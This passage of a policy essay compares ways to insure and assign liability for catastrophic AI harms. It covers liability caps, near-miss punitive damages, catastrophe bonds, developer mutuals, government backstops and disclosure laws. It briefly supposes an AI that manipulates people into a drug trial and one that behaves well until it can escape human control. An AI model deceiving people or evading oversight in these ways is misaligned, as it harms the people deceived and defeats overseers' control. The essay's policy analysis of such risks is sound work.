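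Each feature makes the risk easier to insure. Strict liability removes much of the guesswork about what a court will decide. In the earlier example of a $5 billion attack, that guesswork alone made the expected loss uncertain by a factor of eight. Exclusive liability reduces accumulation risk, because one disaster produces claims on the developer's insurance instead of thousands of its customers' policies. Ordinary American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them.

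Bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay, so the upper limit is less of a favour to developers than it appears. Trout would set the legal limit well above what a developer could pay itself and have insurance cover the difference. Trout argues that raising the limit far beyond about $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful.

Nobody sells insurance on that scale. The figure is 4,000 times the largest limit that specialist AI insurers advertise, and almost a third of the capital behind the world's reinsurers. A law that required anything near that amount would in effect ban frontier development, unless the government provided most of the cover. Trout expects governments to reinsure or indemnify losses that are strictly uninsurable. A realistic requirement would start much lower, perhaps in the hundreds of millions. At that level, premiums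 alone would do little to solve the judgment-proof problem, and the requirement would be useful mainly because it gave an insurer the right to inspect.

Exclusive liability can also be unfair. Tran recounts that Germany and Austria objected to it when European countries negotiated a nuclear treaty, because it protects other people whose negligence contributed to the accident. Under this rule, victims of an AI disaster could not sue a power company that had switched off a model's safeguards and connected the model to the grid, though the developer might still recover money from the company afterwards. Deciding who should bear the liability is also harder for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor has one operator, but a start-up with few assets may have retrained an open model that a much larger company released.

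The law professor Gabriel Weil rejects the upper limit altogether. He argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a limit makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He thinks its main purpose should be to make developers treat catastrophic risks as threats to their own business.

### Charging developers for near misses

Because nobody can collect a $2 trillion judgment, Weil would have courts make developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. In one example, a drug company's AI system can't recruit enough volunteers for a clinical trial honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate the people harmed. Weil would add punitive damages for the larger danger, because a system that deceives people in a drug trial might do far worse if it had more power.

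This can work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. The developer with $20 billion has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. If 1,000 near misses happen for every disaster, a court could charge $2 billion for each one, and over time the developer would pay for all of the expected harm. If only ten happen for every disaster, the court would have to charge $200 billion for each one, ten times what the developer can pay. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that punitive damages would probably fail in the second case.

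A court would also have to estimate how large the disaster could have been and how close it came to happening, and damages would vary as widely as experts' estimates do. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. If the people in the drug trial won $10 million in compensation, $2 billion in punitive damages would be 200 times that. Legislators might avoid this limit by turning the charge into a fine, but they would still need the estimate of the disaster's size and likelihood.

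A company that expects to pay $2 billion for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide it. Some disasters might come without warning, for instance if an AI system behaved well until it could escape human control. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that liability handles such cases badly, and that developers could move to countries with weaker rules. Governments that use AI may be immune from lawsuits, and the threat of damages has little effect on officials anyway.

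### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond avoids the problem of an insolvent payer, because investors put up the money before anything goes wrong. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a commentary by Reti and Weil in AI Frontiers, proposes them for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity, which would sell the bond and keep the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If an AI catastrophe that met the bond's definition happened, the entity would use some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount.

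Investors in these bonds usually want to be paid several times their expected loss. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add four to six times that for the uncertainty, which makes a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five large developers each spent $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

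Even $5 billion is only a tenth of the $50 billion threshold for a societal-scale loss. Bonds for the full $50 billion would cost developers $5 billion to $7 billion a year at the same coupon. Insurance of $500 million for a single-reactor nuclear site costs about $1.1 million a year, or 0.22% of the cover, so an AI bond would cost at least 45 times as much per dollar of cover. Trout and colleagues point out that catastrophe bonds are expensive because investors must put up the full amount, and that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market.

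The contract also has to define what counts as a catastrophe. Payment could depend on a court awarding damages, which is accurate but may take years. It could instead depend on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources without permission. That would be faster, but the measurement might not match the harm. A third option is to pay once AI losses across the whole industry pass a set figure. Nobody would then have to prove which company was at fault, but careful developers would help pay for losses caused by careless ones. Reti and Weil suggest a combination, such as putting the money in escrow after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

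To reward safety, the coupon would depend partly on a developer's score in an independent safety index. The saving would be small at first. If a developer with $100 million of cover improved its score enough to cut its coupon from 14% to 10%, it would save $4 million a year. The largest developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance, according to Reti and Weil. Publishing the scores might influence developers more than the discount would.

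Investors may not want the bonds. A hurricane has little effect on technology shares, but an AI catastrophe would probably make them fall, so investors could lose money on their bonds and shares at once. Reti and Weil argue that failure to sell the bonds at a plausible price would suggest that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It could equally mean that investors couldn't judge the risk, since developers know far more about their models than investors do.

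### A mutual owned by the developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. In Trout's preferred version, AI companies would insure one another against catastrophes and pay premiums based on their safety and level of activity. No single company would control the board. Trout argues that a mutual could pay for safety research that benefits everyone, set common standards and inspect its members. Without intervention, the largest companies would probably insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries and so cannot discipline their parent companies.

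Nuclear utilities own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. According to Trout, the institute once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by showing their board and the federal regulator the warnings the two had ignored. The AI industry has no body with that kind of power over a developer's management.

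But the nuclear mutual insures the plants themselves. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cover at each site for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and only the mutual provides it. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, covers harm to the public. A utility has strong reason to protect a reactor worth billions, so its interests largely match the mutual's. An AI mutual would mostly cover harm to other people, which members have less reason of their own to prevent.

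A mutual would also have very few members. If five developers promised the same $15 billion as the reactor owners, each would owe $3 billion, 19 times the current charge for one reactor. They might find it hardest to raise the money when the mutual needed it, because an AI disaster could drive investors and customers away from the whole industry. Companies this rich seem able to fund a mutual in the tens of billions, but it would do more to inspect its members, with money at stake, than to spread risk. Trout accepts that pooling isn't very effective against catastrophes and bases the case for a mutual mainly on the inspections.

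If AI companies wouldn't form a mutual voluntarily, Trout would have the government require catastrophe insurance and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint company. Premiums would be higher and relations more hostile than under a mutual. The US already exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law, though a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit an AI company.

### The American terrorism backstop

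Congress responded to the collapse of terrorism insurance after September 2001 with a government backstop, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. It differs from the nuclear scheme mainly in who pays the second layer:

| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| First payer | The site's $500 million policy | Each insurer, up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the covered lines |
| Second payer | All reactor owners, up to about $15.8 billion | The government, which pays 80% of the rest until total losses reach $100 billion |
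| Beyond that | Congress considers more relief | No federal cover |

According to *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (Webel 2022), a report for Congress, an attack counts only if the Treasury certifies it, and the government pays only if insured losses exceed $200 million. An insurer with $10 billion of relevant premiums and $5 billion of claims would pay the first $2 billion. The government would pay 80% of the remaining $3 billion, or $2.4 billion. If total insured losses were below a threshold ($42.7 billion in 2022), the Treasury would then have to impose surcharges on commercial insurance across the country to recover 140% of what it had paid. Above that threshold, taxpayers could bear much of the cost.

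The market recovered, and by 2019 about 78% of commercial policyholders were buying terrorism cover, at an average cost of about 1.7% of their premiums. No attack had led to a federal payment by March 2022, so the recovery shows that the promise reassured insurers, but not how well the scheme would work after a large attack. The law expires at the end of 2027. *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that both houses of Congress had passed seven-year extensions but still had to reconcile their different thresholds.

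Critics say the backstop encourages carelessness because insurers pay nothing for it in advance, but the evidence is limited. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011), in *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, found that insurers diversified their terrorism policies much less than their ordinary property policies, which have no such backstop. The study calls this "tentative evidence for moral hazard", but it doesn't show that property owners reduced their own security.

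For AI, how insurers spread their policies may matter more. An insurer that expects the government to pay for the worst outcomes has less reason to avoid covering thousands of companies that all depend on the same model. A free backstop could therefore increase the accumulation risk it is meant to cover.

### A staged backstop for AI

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI modeled on the one for nuclear power. Private insurers would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would cover losses into the low tens of billions, and the government would pay for losses above that. The backstop could cover losses too large for any private arrangement, given that Congress approved more than $4 trillion in pandemic relief in 2020 and 2021.

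CSIS would introduce the parts in stages. First, the government would collect data on AI incidents, including confidential reports of near misses, and state regulators would map which losses businesses can't insure. Congress would then set the size of the backstop. CSIS argues that if private insurance develops well, the backstop will cost nothing because it will never pay out. That ignores the risk-taking a guarantee can encourage for years before anyone claims on it. Waiting for data also has limits, because a record of ordinary incidents would help to set the private layer but not the government's, and a disaster might happen while the data is still being collected.

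The law would have to define the disaster precisely, or insurers and the government could spend years in court, as Merck did over the war exclusion in its policies. CSIS wants Congress to specify the kind of model failure, the minimum total loss and the official who decides. The existing terrorism law applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, whether or not the attackers used AI, but it would not cover the same damage if an AI system caused it by accident.

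The best argument for a backstop is that the government already provides one without charging for it. Trout and colleagues observe that no government can credibly promise to refuse help to disaster victims or vital industries. If the government is going to pay anyway, it might as well set terms beforehand, such as security requirements, disclosure and a premium. They report that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net income. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models, which would provide information about weapons and hacking risks that no private tester could offer.

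### Victims in other countries

An American backstop would do little for a family in Kenya or a hospital in Poland harmed by a Californian model. Tran looks for precedents in treaties and international funds. Under Europe's Paris Convention on nuclear accidents, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the plant's host country at least €500 million, and the member countries together at least €300 million. Claims go to the operator, and victims don't have to prove fault. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international bodies set up a no-fault scheme to compensate people injured by vaccines, including people in countries where courts barely functioned.

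The nuclear tiers add up to €1.5 billion, about the size of Anthropic's copyright settlement, so copying them would not cover a catastrophe. They also help only if the country where the accident happens has joined. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the two main nuclear treaties when its reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to other countries. An AI fund without the United States and China would have the same defect, and Tran expects their rivalry to make agreement difficult. Poorer countries might not be able to afford contributions as large as Europe's.

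Tran also questions whether public money belongs in such a fund. Vaccines protected everybody, but AI companies develop their models mainly for profit, so taxpayers could pay for the losses while shareholders kept the gains. Tran sets out principles and deliberately does not propose an institution. The most achievable step may be Weil's suggestion of treaties under which countries enforce each other's liability judgments. These would let victims abroad reach a developer's assets but would not increase the amount available to compensate them.

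### Does insurance make companies safer?

Trout's proposal and the mutual both assume that insurers can reduce risk as well as pay for losses. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt this because of what happened with cyber insurance. Cyber insurers judged a customer's security mostly through long questionnaires, which didn't show whether safeguards were set up properly. They based premiums largely on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. More thorough inspections would have annoyed customers, who could switch to a competitor.

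Cyber insurers also learned less from their claims than one might expect. After a break-in, the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, in case a plaintiff got hold of the report. Insurers did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be worse for AI insurers, because experts agree even less about which AI safeguards work.

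Trout accepts much of this history but thinks it is out of date. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and generally insist on certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. AI systems also cost less to test than nuclear plants. Even a crude premium that rises with a company's size and use of AI makes the company pay something for the risk of expanding quickly.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, divides the disagreement into two questions. The first is how badly companies would behave without insurance. An insurer with its own money at risk could improve the behavior of companies that are judgment-proof, overconfident or racing each other, but insurance could only weaken the incentives of companies that already had good reasons to be careful. The second is whether the insurer is able and motivated to improve that behavior, which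 depends on the kind of risk, customer, insurer and market. By this test, insurance helps least with small product failures, which customers punish anyway, and most with catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic AI risks, encouraging a single specialist insurer and barring developers from using their own captive insurers.

That would remove the competition that made cyber insurers timid. Nuclear insurers worked under similar conditions, and Trout also credits them with good judgement. In the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one every 20,000. Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten.

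It is hard to say how much of that improvement insurers caused, because the NRC licensed and inspected the same plants throughout and tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Reactors also change much more slowly than AI models, so an inspector's experience stays useful for decades. Schwarcz and Wolff seem right about the broad market for AI insurance, where thousands of customers can shop around. Trout has a reasonable case for a compulsory monopoly that covers a few developers, but nobody has tried one on a technology that changes this fast.

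Both sides want governments to make companies disclose incidents. Trout agrees that insurers sometimes consider it safer to invest in lawyers than in engineers, and that the solution is disclosure rules and clearer liability. Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurance would be stronger today if mandatory reporting had started 20 years ago.

### Harm that money can't repair

Compensation can pay to rebuild a power station, but some harm is irreversible. Promising compensation in advance can still help prevent such harm by making developers more careful, but only to the extent that they expect to pay. Developers don't expect to pay for the worst outcomes, so the promise doesn't make them more careful about those.

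This is why some people would rather regulate developers before any harm occurs. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that combined safety rules with liability. Anthropic asked legislators to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" and to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Weil replied that this approach could not work for the extinction risk that Anthropic's own chief executive had warned about. The governor vetoed the bill.

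SB 53, which California enacted the next year, relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Schwarcz and Wolff approve of this approach, partly because the reports will give insurers and governments better data. But they note that the law limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. A company with $500 million of annual revenue earns that in about 18 hours. The limit applies to violations of SB 53, and victims can still sue for damages under ordinary law. Developers also write their own plans, so a company could meet the requirement to follow its plan even if the plan is weak.

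Outside testing would address that weakness. CSIS reports that Illinois and New York now require frontier developers to have audits by third parties, but neither state licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence. Connecticut will license up to five verification organisations in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and companies that pass will be able to use the result as evidence in court. Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. CSIS answers that the state would license these verifiers and that the state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but a verifier that fails a big customer could still lose its business. (Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of these organisations, funded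 the CSIS report.)

A federal version exists only as a proposal. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. It would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire a federally licensed verifier within a year and again every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, which might include parts of SB 53. Any bill that hasn't passed when a new Congress takes office in January 2027 will have to start again.

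The strictest option is to make developers prove that a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. Weil treats this as a fallback if near misses are too rare for punitive damages to work. Because it wouldn't depend on a developer's ability to pay, it would apply to a bankrupt start-up as much as to a rich company. But AI researchers have no test that reliably shows how a more capable model will behave after release, whereas drug trials measure effects that doctors understand fairly well. A regulator would have to choose between approving models on weak evidence and blocking useful ones for years. Developers also run agents inside their own companies before release, so the requirement would have to apply before internal use as well, and testers would need access to unreleased models.
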